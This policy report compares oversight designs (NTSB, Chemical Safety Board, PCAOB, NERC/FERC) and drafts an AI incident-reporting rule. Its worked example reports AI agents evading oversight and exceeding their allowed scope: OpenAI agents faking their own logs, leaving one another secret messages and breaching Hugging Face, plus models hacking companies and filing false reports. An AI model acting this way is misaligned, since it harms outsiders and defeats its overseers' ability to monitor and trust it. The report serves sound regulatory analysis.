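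The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, publishes an acceptance rate for its safety recommendations. The rate was 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*. The figures are so steady that they are probably running totals, in which one bad year would hardly show. The rate also counts open recommendations as accepted if the recipient's plans satisfy the NTSB, and excludes those the NTSB reconsidered or replaced. By the late 2000s, the NTSB had sent about 4,400 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The official acceptance rate for these was about 82%, but only 70% had ended in action that the NTSB accepted. Another 10% were still open.

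The record since then looks similar. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. *Up in the Air*, a journalistic analysis by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or superseded, though "superseded" does not always mean the FAA refused. A 2016 recommendation to the FAA that is still open would require flight data recorders on charter and other for-hire aircraft. The NTSB has repeated it five times, and at least 19 people died in the crashes that prompted the repeats.

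The FAA rejects some NTSB recommendations because of cost. It has to show that an expensive rule is worth its price, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next crash. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that a board changed anything, since the regulator may have already planned the same steps and a cautious board may ask only for easy ones. Roggow (2025) notes in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* that there has been little comprehensive research on the recommendations since a review covering 1967 to 1995.

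Both boards are small for their work. Government Executive (2023) reported that the NTSB had about 400 employees in 2023, the same as 20 years earlier, and that its average investigation grew from 19 months in 2016 to 22 in 2020. In September 2025, the Chemical Safety Board had 42 staff, a budget of $14.4 million and two of its five board seats filled. Companies reported 120 serious incidents to it that year, and it sent investigators to six. The four final reports it issued took between 365 and 465 days. In four recent cases, however, it published its first factual update 41 to 54 days after the accident.

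The NTSB supplements its staff by making the airline, manufacturer and unions "parties" to an investigation. Their engineers help collect the facts under the NTSB's direction but take no part in its analysis. An AI investigator would need a similar arrangement, because few outsiders can interpret a developer's internal logs.

Whether an investigating agency survives depends on who created it. The administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in its 2026 budget, but Congress kept funding it, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that the American Chemistry Council, the chemical companies' trade association, lobbied to keep the Board. In May 2026, after a tank rupture killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington,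 OPB (2026) reported that the next proposed budget could end the Board's funding before it finished investigating.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the nearest equivalent for computer systems, had weaker safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order, without subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a blunt report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members, and no statute prevented this.

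### Who writes the draft

An agency needs enough staff to write all the rules itself. The FDA did not have enough, and device standards went unwritten. After two failures in the early 2000s, Congress tried other arrangements. It put a new public board in charge of audit standards and let the electricity industry keep drafting grid standards, which a regulator could reject.

Until 2002, the accounting profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the standards for auditing American companies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that year, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved accounts that hid large debts. Exactly two of the PCAOB's five members must be current or former certified accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints all five and approves the board's standards. Listed companies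 and brokers pay a compulsory fee to fund the PCAOB, so it does not depend on money from the audit firms it inspects.

The new board needed standards at once, so in April 2003 it adopted the profession's existing ones as "interim" standards, in a release that the AICPA (2004) reprinted in its own handbook. The PCAOB replaced some of the interim standards within a few years and the ones on assessing risk in 2010. The Accountant describes a 1991 AICPA text on checking a company's figures with its banks and customers, which lasted until the PCAOB adopted a successor in 2023. The standards on an auditor's general responsibilities lasted until 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024).

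The rules on quality control, which is how an audit firm makes sure its own audits are sound, have lasted longest. Until 15 December 2026, firms must follow the profession's text as it stood 23 years and eight months earlier, on 16 April 2003, according to the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards*. Even after 15 December 2026, the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)* keeps some of the profession's 2003 ethics rulings in force.

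The SEC approved the replacement, QC 1000, by three votes to two in September 2024. It would have required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to have an outside reviewer able to exercise independent judgement, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. Peirce (2024), who dissented, accepted that the old text was outdated but thought the PCAOB had cut the process short after five years of work.

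Audit firms objected to the cost. SEC chair Paul Atkins reportedly pushed for a delay because of their feedback (Lynn, 2026, *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*), and the PCAOB moved the start back a year. Atkins had also asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, which she did in July 2025 (Parker Poe, 2026). In September 2026 the PCAOB's new members voted unanimously to drop the outside reviewer. They also dropped a requirement that firms with no relevant audit work still design a quality system (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The SEC approved the changes in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

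The PCAOB (2026) says the changes seek to cut costs without compromising investor protection, but nobody can test that before the standard takes effect. Other evidence suggests lighter oversight. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before Williams left and five afterwards, by Cornerstone Research's count. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also invited the public to comment on its agenda for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

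A new government is entitled to change a regulator's priorities, but the history shows that a public board answers to whoever appoints its members, and that audit firms could still influence the wording of standards through the SEC. The best evidence in the PCAOB's favour concerns its inspections. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors whose home countries let the PCAOB inspect them were more willing to warn that a client might fail than auditors in countries that refused. This finding supports having a public inspector but provides little evidence about who should write the standards.

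On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An industry council already had reliability standards, but they were voluntary. In 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable. The council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts them, and its members vote on them in groups that include utilities, generators and large and small customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it cannot write the text itself.

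FERC used these powers from the start. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and told NERC to change 56 of the 83. The approved standards became binding that June, less than four years after the blackout. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security, and NERC delivered it in 77. The standard covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC made NERC delete "widespread", a word that could have excused some sites. But after the industry objected, FERC dropped its own proposal to let governments add sites to a utility's list.

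The design fails when the regulator does not use its power. Cold weather disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, and federal staff recommended better preparation for winter, but the result was only a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 plants froze again, and Texas counted 246 deaths from the storm. Binding cold-weather requirements did not take effect until April 2023. NERC's members can also resist an order from FERC. In 2024 they voted down a standard for solar and wind plants that FERC had demanded, and NERC's board had to invoke a special procedure.

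Both arrangements began with industry text because no other text existed. FERC reviewed the whole set and ordered changes at adoption, while the PCAOB adopted its set unaltered and planned to replace it later. For an agency with few staff, review at adoption seems better. If a deadline makes that impossible, each borrowed provision should have its own expiry date.

### Consultation

Meeting logs are easy to keep and can reveal an imbalance in access, but they don't correct it by themselves. The bank regulators' logs for the Volcker rule let Kimberly Krawiec measure how far financial firms dominated the early meetings. The White House budget office has long published its meetings on draft rules, along with the papers visitors leave behind, yet Haeder and Yackee still found a business advantage there. Logging can also push conversations to people who keep no logs, such as legislators' staff.

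A rulemaker can also ask who wrote a submission. American federal courts already require outsiders who file briefs to state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the text and who paid for it. An agency could ask the same of anyone who submits draft wording. Since June 2024, German ministries have had to state in the explanation attached to a draft law when lobbyists substantially shaped its content. This rule relies on officials to judge their own drafts, and it is too recent for good evidence of its effect.

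Paying someone to represent the public addresses the problem that logs only expose. The United States already funds representation for one side through the SBA's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms before a proposal appears. Many states also pay a consumer advocate to argue in electricity rate cases. A 2014 study by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators in states with an advocate allowed utilities lower returns. This is the best evidence for any consultation safeguard. However, states that create advocates may differ in other ways, and a rate case involves a clearer number to argue over than a safety rule does.

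In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission paid groups to take part in its rulemakings. Critics complained that it chose groups that agreed with it, and Congress later ended the programme. A public advocate avoids that objection if it has its own budget that the agency does not control. The PCAOB's investor advisers are less independent because the PCAOB appoints them, as it did again in January (PCAOB, 2026).

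Redlines, which mark every change between two versions, would save a researcher much of the work of a text trace. A 1993 executive order already requires agencies to identify the changes they make to significant rules at the White House's suggestion. Congressional auditors found in 2009 that agencies did not always identify these changes clearly. A redline is more useful with a reason and a name beside each change, as in OSHA's 1992 preamble. A redline cannot show what a firm supplied before the first draft.

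Wei and colleagues suggest remedies for some of the ways AI companies influence policy. They suggest transparency and stronger civil society groups to counter lobbying, and early access for outsiders to counter agenda-setting. They offer no remedy for procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee, or for officials' deference to people like themselves, and call for more research on both.

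### Adoption

After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, Congress barred the federal pipeline regulator from adopting private standards that the public could not read online for free. In 2013, before the ban had much effect, Congress gave the regulator more time and dropped the word "online". The regulator then persuaded most of the standards bodies it relied on to offer free viewing copies.

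Standards bodies object to free access because sales of the standards fund the drafting. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post private standards that had become law, and the court found little evidence that earlier postings had hurt sales. No study shows that free access makes rules safer. The argument for free access is that people should be able to read the law that binds them and cannot comment on a clause they have not seen. Read-only copies help people read the rules more than they help them comment, since many do not allow copying or printing.

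An agency also chooses between citing a fixed edition of a standard and citing whichever edition is current. Citing the current edition would let a private committee change the law without any official reading the change. A fixed edition goes out of date, and the PCAOB's freeze at 16 April 2003 is an extreme example. The FDA's partial recognition of device standards is a workable compromise, but it requires staff to read each edition.

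Where a rule relies on a firm's own plan or model, the agency can set a minimum requirement, as the Basel Committee's output floor does for bank capital. But the agency has to choose the number, and a floor that is too low has no effect, while one that is too high makes the firm's own model irrelevant. The agency therefore needs a few numbers it can justify, and it can leave the rest to the firm.

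### After the rule takes effect

Expiry dates force agencies to reconsider their rules, but they also help firms that oppose a rule, because delaying its renewal is enough to make it lapse. In January 2021, the US health department adopted a regulation under which most of its rules would have expired unless it reviewed them in time. The department withdrew the regulation in 2022, before any rule had expired. Setting a review date but leaving the rule in force is safer, but agencies neglect such reviews. A 1980 US law requires agencies to review rules that burden many small firms within ten years of issuing them, and congressional auditors have found that agencies interpret this requirement very differently.

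An expiry date is better used on borrowed text, with a default that the industry likes less than a decision. If a stricter threshold written by the agency will replace an interim one on its expiry date, firms have a reason to supply evidence quickly.

Reviewing a rule requires data on what happened under it. In 1990 Congress told the Chemical Safety Board to require companies to report serious releases. The reporting rule took effect in March 2020, after a court ordered the Board to write it, and companies had filed more than 555 reports by September 2025. If the rule had existed from the start, researchers could have checked OSHA's 80% forecast. The patient registries that exposed the fault in metal hips are the clearest evidence that outcome data can reveal problems a standard missed.

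Officials who hope to work for a firm may go easy on it. A 2018 study of American patent examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that they granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left to defend companies had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed skill. Officials who leave can also take confidential information with them. A former PCAOB inspector joined the audit firm KPMG in 2015 and brought lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. A waiting period would have slowed that leak, but waiting periods also discourage specialists from joining the government.

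Nearly every other safeguard depends on technical staff inside the agency to read the draft, question the model and set the minimum requirements. The PCAOB can pay its staff more than the civil service does. Industry money can also pay for staff, but it can give companies leverage over the agency. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that user fees from the companies the FDA regulates fund about 65% of its work. The FDA negotiates the fees with those companies every five years and then reports to them on how it spent the money. A compulsory fee set by the legislature, with no negotiation over its use, would raise the same money and give companies less leverage.

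### What could work for AI now

An agency such as NIST could adopt the cheapest safeguards without new law. It could publish a redline of the next version of the Key Practices, log its meetings with developers, ask who wrote any wording it receives, and cite fixed editions. Most of this work is clerical, and AI systems can reduce it further by quickly comparing drafts and sorting comments. However, an agency should not rely on a single developer's model to judge text that the developer may have written.

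AI develops so quickly that a final investigation report taking more than a year would describe models that developers had already replaced. Factual updates within about seven weeks would be more useful to a rulemaker. A small staff cannot reopen a whole rule every six months, but it could schedule frequent reviews of the few numbers most likely to become outdated, such as the computing power that defines a covered model, and review general duties less often.

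Stronger safeguards require Congress to act. An independent AI investigator would need subpoena power and a legal requirement that developers keep their logs. A new body could take years to start. Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, for example, but it did not begin work until 1998. Giving the job to an existing investigator would be faster. The AI Now Institute also advises that any new statute should expressly let the agency interpret ambiguous terms, because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of them.

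FERC's power to order a draft standard and send it back for revision suits a thinly staffed regulator better than a new board that writes every rule. For AI, the drafting body would have to include members other than developers, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, and the agency would need the power to impose its own minimum standard if the drafters missed the deadline. The European Commission already comes close to this, since it can refuse a standard and write common specifications instead.

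The table lists each safeguard with the route of influence it closes. "Evidence" means evidence that the safeguard improves rules or outcomes, not just that it makes influence easier to see.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Main cost | Evidence | For AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigator | Companies controlling the facts; ready-made industry text, if it proposes rules | Staff, and a year or more per report | Moderate: regulators accept most NTSB advice, but nobody knows what they would have done without it | Needs Congress; early factual updates matter most |
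| Public drafting board | Adopting a trade body's text | Decades to replace the borrowed text | Mixed: better for inspection than for drafting | Too slow as a first step |
| Industry draft that a regulator can send back | Trade association drafts going through unchanged | A small expert staff and firm deadlines | Moderate: good cases and one long failure | Needs Congress; best fit for few staff |
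| Meeting logs | Private meetings | Clerical time | Weak: they expose imbalance without correcting it | Yes |
| Statement of who wrote a draft | Undisclosed drafts | Clerical time | None yet | Yes |
| Funded public advocate | One-sided comments and meetings | A separate budget | Moderate, from electricity rates | Needs money, which Congress controls |
| Published redlines | Late changes that nobody can attribute | Clerical time | Weak | Yes |
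| Free access to cited standards | Incorporation by reference | Lost sales or a licence fee | None on safety | Yes, as a condition of citing |
| Fixed editions | Private bodies changing the law unseen | Regular updating | Clear on control; the text ages | Yes |
| Agency floor | Firms' own plans and models | Staff to set and defend a number | Strong that optimism pays without one; little yet on outcomes | Yes, for a few numbers, where the agency can bind firms |
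| Review or expiry dates | Borrowed text becoming permanent | Staff time; risk of losing the rule | Weak | Yes, on the numbers that age fastest |
| Outcome data | Weak rules that nobody can identify | Reporting by firms | Strong at finding faults | Partly; broad reporting needs legal force |
| Limits on job moves | Officials favouring future employers | Harder recruitment | Mixed | Only with better pay |
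| In-house technical staff | Dependence on industry's expertise | Salaries | Little direct evidence, but most other safeguards need it | Yes, as far as budgets allow |

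## Worked example: an AI incident-reporting rule

No US federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report an escaped agent. In October the White House task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Michael's staff will have to decide who must report, what counts as an incident, how soon a report is due and whether anyone investigates.

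### The duties that already exist

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers above set levels of computing and training cost | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which require death or injury | Essentially California's definition | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
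| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days by severity |
| Outside investigation | Not required; a state office reviews reports | Not required; a new state office monitors incidents | Not required; the Commission's AI Office may investigate |

Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script*, an analysis from the think tank CEPA, that Illinois has adopted a law with the same deadline as New York's and much the same definition. They add that no escape so far has clearly met that definition.

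The EU code sets four reporting deadlines: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines can be traced to the AI Act, which uses them for high-risk systems, and before that to the EU's 2017 medical device regulation.

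OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act obliged OpenAI to report at all, because the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

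At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
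2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

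Nobody died or was injured in the breach, which rules out the first and third definitions, and the damage fell far short of what the second requires. The fourth comes closest to applying. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's investigation, and the test they were taking measured hacking rather than deception. The fourth definition therefore applies if their deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that. Without the words "causing death or bodily injury" in the third definition, OpenAI would have had to report.

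The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition. It told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Amendments both tightened and loosened the bill. In July 2025 it defined catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the final version lowered that figure to 50. But the legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a duty to report code theft, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A September Assembly analysis says some of the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic gave technical assistance on the bill and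 that the bill's author held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group. Neither fact shows who asked for a particular cut.

SB 53 may still show a trace of the editing. It defines a critical safety incident twice, once for reporting and once for protecting whistleblowers. The whistleblower definition also covers theft of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". A theft of weights that cost a developer a fortune would meet that definition, but the developer would not have to report it. The drafters may have wanted a wider definition for employees, or they may have narrowed one copy and missed the other.

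The benchmark for near misses is clearer. The expert group whose work SB 53 drew on had recommended tracking them, according to *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law does not require reports of near misses, except some that might fit the fourth definition.

In August OpenAI asked California to widen the law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's "confidential information". This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, and "could" might also bring in some near misses. But "and" makes both conditions necessary, so the law would not cover Anthropic's false visa applications, which compromised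 no confidential information, or an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network. Replacing "and" with "or" would widen the duty considerably.

California may soon rewrite the definition. A state report released on 18 November recommends expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Three of the four outside experts it names are professors, and none is listed as working for an AI developer. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

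### Three definitions and 1,000 invented events

Suppose a developer's monitors log 1,000 unexpected events in a year (all figures in this example are invented). "Harm" means injury, financial loss or exposure of private data, and nobody is injured. A full report takes the developer 40 hours and the agency 10, with each hour costing $150.

| Invented event | Number | Reported if harm only | Reported if any breach of controls | Reported if breach or near miss |
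|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks a control and harms an outsider | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent follows its instructions and harms an outsider | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent breaks a control and reaches an outsider without harm | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Agent breaks a control inside the company | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Near miss | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Harmless oddity or false alarm | 595 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total reports** | | **10** | **100** | **400** |
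| **Staff hours** | | 500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| **Cost** | | $75,000 | $750,000 | $3 million |

SB 53's present definition would probably capture none of the 1,000, since nobody was hurt and no loss came near $1 billion.

The harm-only definition creates little reporting work but misses 95 of the 100 breaches. Whether an escaped agent does damage depends partly on what it reaches, so those 95 may reveal the same faults as the five that caused harm. The two wider definitions miss the five cases in which an agent followed its instructions and still harmed someone.

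The number of near misses is the least certain figure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. According to Paper Notes' summary, it draws on hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, and on an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. The first figure implies four or five harmless events per harmful one, and the second implies 300. The invented set has 30 near misses per harmful event. A developer that read "near miss" narrowly might report 30 instead of 300, so the widest definition of an incident also leaves the developer the most discretion.

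Developers have a reasonable case against over-reporting. Writing reports takes engineers away from fixing the fault, and a detailed account of a weakness is useful to an attacker if it leaks. Firms that fear a fine will also report anything doubtful, so the agency may overlook the serious cases. If ten developers each filed 400 full reports, reviewing them at ten hours each would take 40,000 hours a year. That is the work of about 22 full-time staff, more than half of the 42 the Chemical Safety Board has for all its work.

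A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports of high-consequence events mandatory and reports of near misses voluntary. This would reduce the burden, but the firms with the worst near misses have the least reason to volunteer them. A short mandatory form for near misses is another option. If each form took the developer two hours and the agency half an hour, the 300 near misses would take 750 hours instead of 15,000.

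### Choosing the other provisions

**Who must report.** Developers would probably favour a threshold based on computing power, because a firm can tell before training whether the rule applies to it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that such thresholds cannot account for agents. It proposes looking at a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. It would also extend reporting along the supply chain, since the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot see what happens to it. The memo cites a June demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread.

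Their criteria fit the danger better but would cover thousands of businesses that an agency could not supervise at first. A narrower extension would cover outside testers. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Anyone who proposes a threshold should have to list the known incidents, and any of their own models, that the threshold would exclude.

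**When the reporting deadline starts.** A developer would want to finish its investigation before reporting, because early accounts are often wrong, while a victim would want to hear within hours. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized for not sharing preliminary findings sooner.

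The 72-hour deadline in New York's law is a familiar compromise. The EU's 2016 data protection law gives firms 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, though the Commission had proposed 24 in 2012. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure also uses 72 hours, counted from when the firm "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred. That wording suits AI incidents because a firm cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its inquiry.

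Even so, a deadline that depends on a firm's belief won't start if the firm doesn't look for incidents. An Anthropic model sent its false tip to Philadelphia police in July, but the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. SB 53's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so the notification might have been on time under that rule. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish the clocks involved. If every report had to give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification, the reports would reveal slow monitoring. Requiring firms to search their logs regularly would limit the delay.

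A developer could honestly argue for keeping logs only briefly, because they are expensive to store and may contain private information. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, but its summary doesn't say for how long. The 180 days in the earlier example of a logging rule would have been too short in one real case. Anthropic found its January break-in only after 30 July, by which time a firm following that rule could have deleted the evidence. A one-year requirement would have preserved it. A developer that asks for less than a year should disclose its storage costs and how long it already keeps logs for its own research.

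GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers may prefer to choose the investigator, since few outsiders can interpret their systems and giving them access creates security risks. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public knows about these limits because the researchers disclosed them, which is a good reason to require such disclosure.

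Investigators' own conflicts of interest matter too, and Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards on them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, offers a simple model of disclosure by listing its contributors' later employers, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Readers have reason to know this because the guide treats how to sort those reports as a choice California still has to make.

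Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not bar their use in court. Criminal liability seems less likely because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own.

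GovAI therefore suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect firms that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, also proposes them, along with deposits that developers get back if they take part in good faith. A developer might ask for immunity for the incident itself, arguing that anything less would discourage reporting. If the developer's wording protects the conduct as well as the report, the victim bears the loss in exchange for the firm's candour.

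### The finished provision

This draft combines a full report for the events that affect outsiders with a short form for the rest.

1. This rule binds any firm that trains a frontier model, and any firm that tests one for its developer, from the start of training.
2. A firm must report an event if an AI agent it operates (a) causes injury, financial loss or exposure of private data to an outsider, or (b) takes an action that the firm did not instruct, exceeds the limits of its task, and reaches an outsider's system, account or official process. A misconfiguration by the firm is no excuse.
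3. The firm must notify the agency and the affected outsider within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the event occurred, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. It must send the agency a full report within 60 days, giving the dates of the event, its discovery and each notification.
4. Every quarter the firm must list breaches of its controls that stayed inside the company, and near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of a breach. The agency must check a random sample against the logs.
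5. The firm must search its agents' logs for such events at least every 30 days. It must keep complete logs, including commands and recorded reasoning, for 365 days, where its agents cannot alter them.
6. The agency may order an investigation of any event. It chooses the investigator and publishes any limits on what the investigator could examine.
7. Nobody may use a report as evidence in a suit for damages. This does not protect the underlying logs and facts, or a late or false report.

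The draft produces 35 full reports and 370 short entries from the invented events, which take 2,675 hours. Checking 60 of the short entries at five hours each brings the total to 2,975 hours, or about $446,000. The draft costs about 60% as much as the any-breach definition and records 405 events instead of 100.

A firm's main temptation is to list a serious event on the short form. If a firm did this with 18 of the 370 entries, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Whether the agency recognized the event as serious would depend on the logs and the agency's staff.

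The trace below compares each line with SB 53. The only line that came from a developer makes the rule stricter.

| Provision | Earliest source found | Label | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Covers training and evaluation | OpenAI's request to California, August 2026 | Industry | Stricter |
| 1. Covers outside testers | None; written for this draft | New | Stricter |
| 2. Harm without a minimum number of victims | Existing databases of AI incidents | Public group | Stricter |
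| 2. Action the firm did not instruct | Key Practices, October 2026, but this draft also covers agents that attackers hijack | Agency, modified | Stricter |
| 3. 72 hours | EU data protection law, 2016 | Other government | Stricter |
| 3. "Reasonably believing" | US cyber incident law, 2022 | Statute | Stricter |
| 3. 24 hours for imminent danger | SB 53, 2025 | Statute | Same |
| 3. Full report within 60 days | EU code of practice, which counts from resolution | Other government, modified | Stricter |
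| 4. Near misses | Key Practices for the definition; US aviation has collected such reports since 1976 | Agency | Stricter |
| 5. Search every 30 days | None; most drafters would think of 30 | Shared practice | Stricter |
| 5. Logs for 365 days | None; chosen because of the January break-in | New | Stricter |
| 6. Independent investigation | GovAI, September 2026 | Public group | Stricter |
| 7. No use in damages suits | Chemical Safety Board statute, 1990, which protects the Board's conclusions | Statute, modified | Looser |
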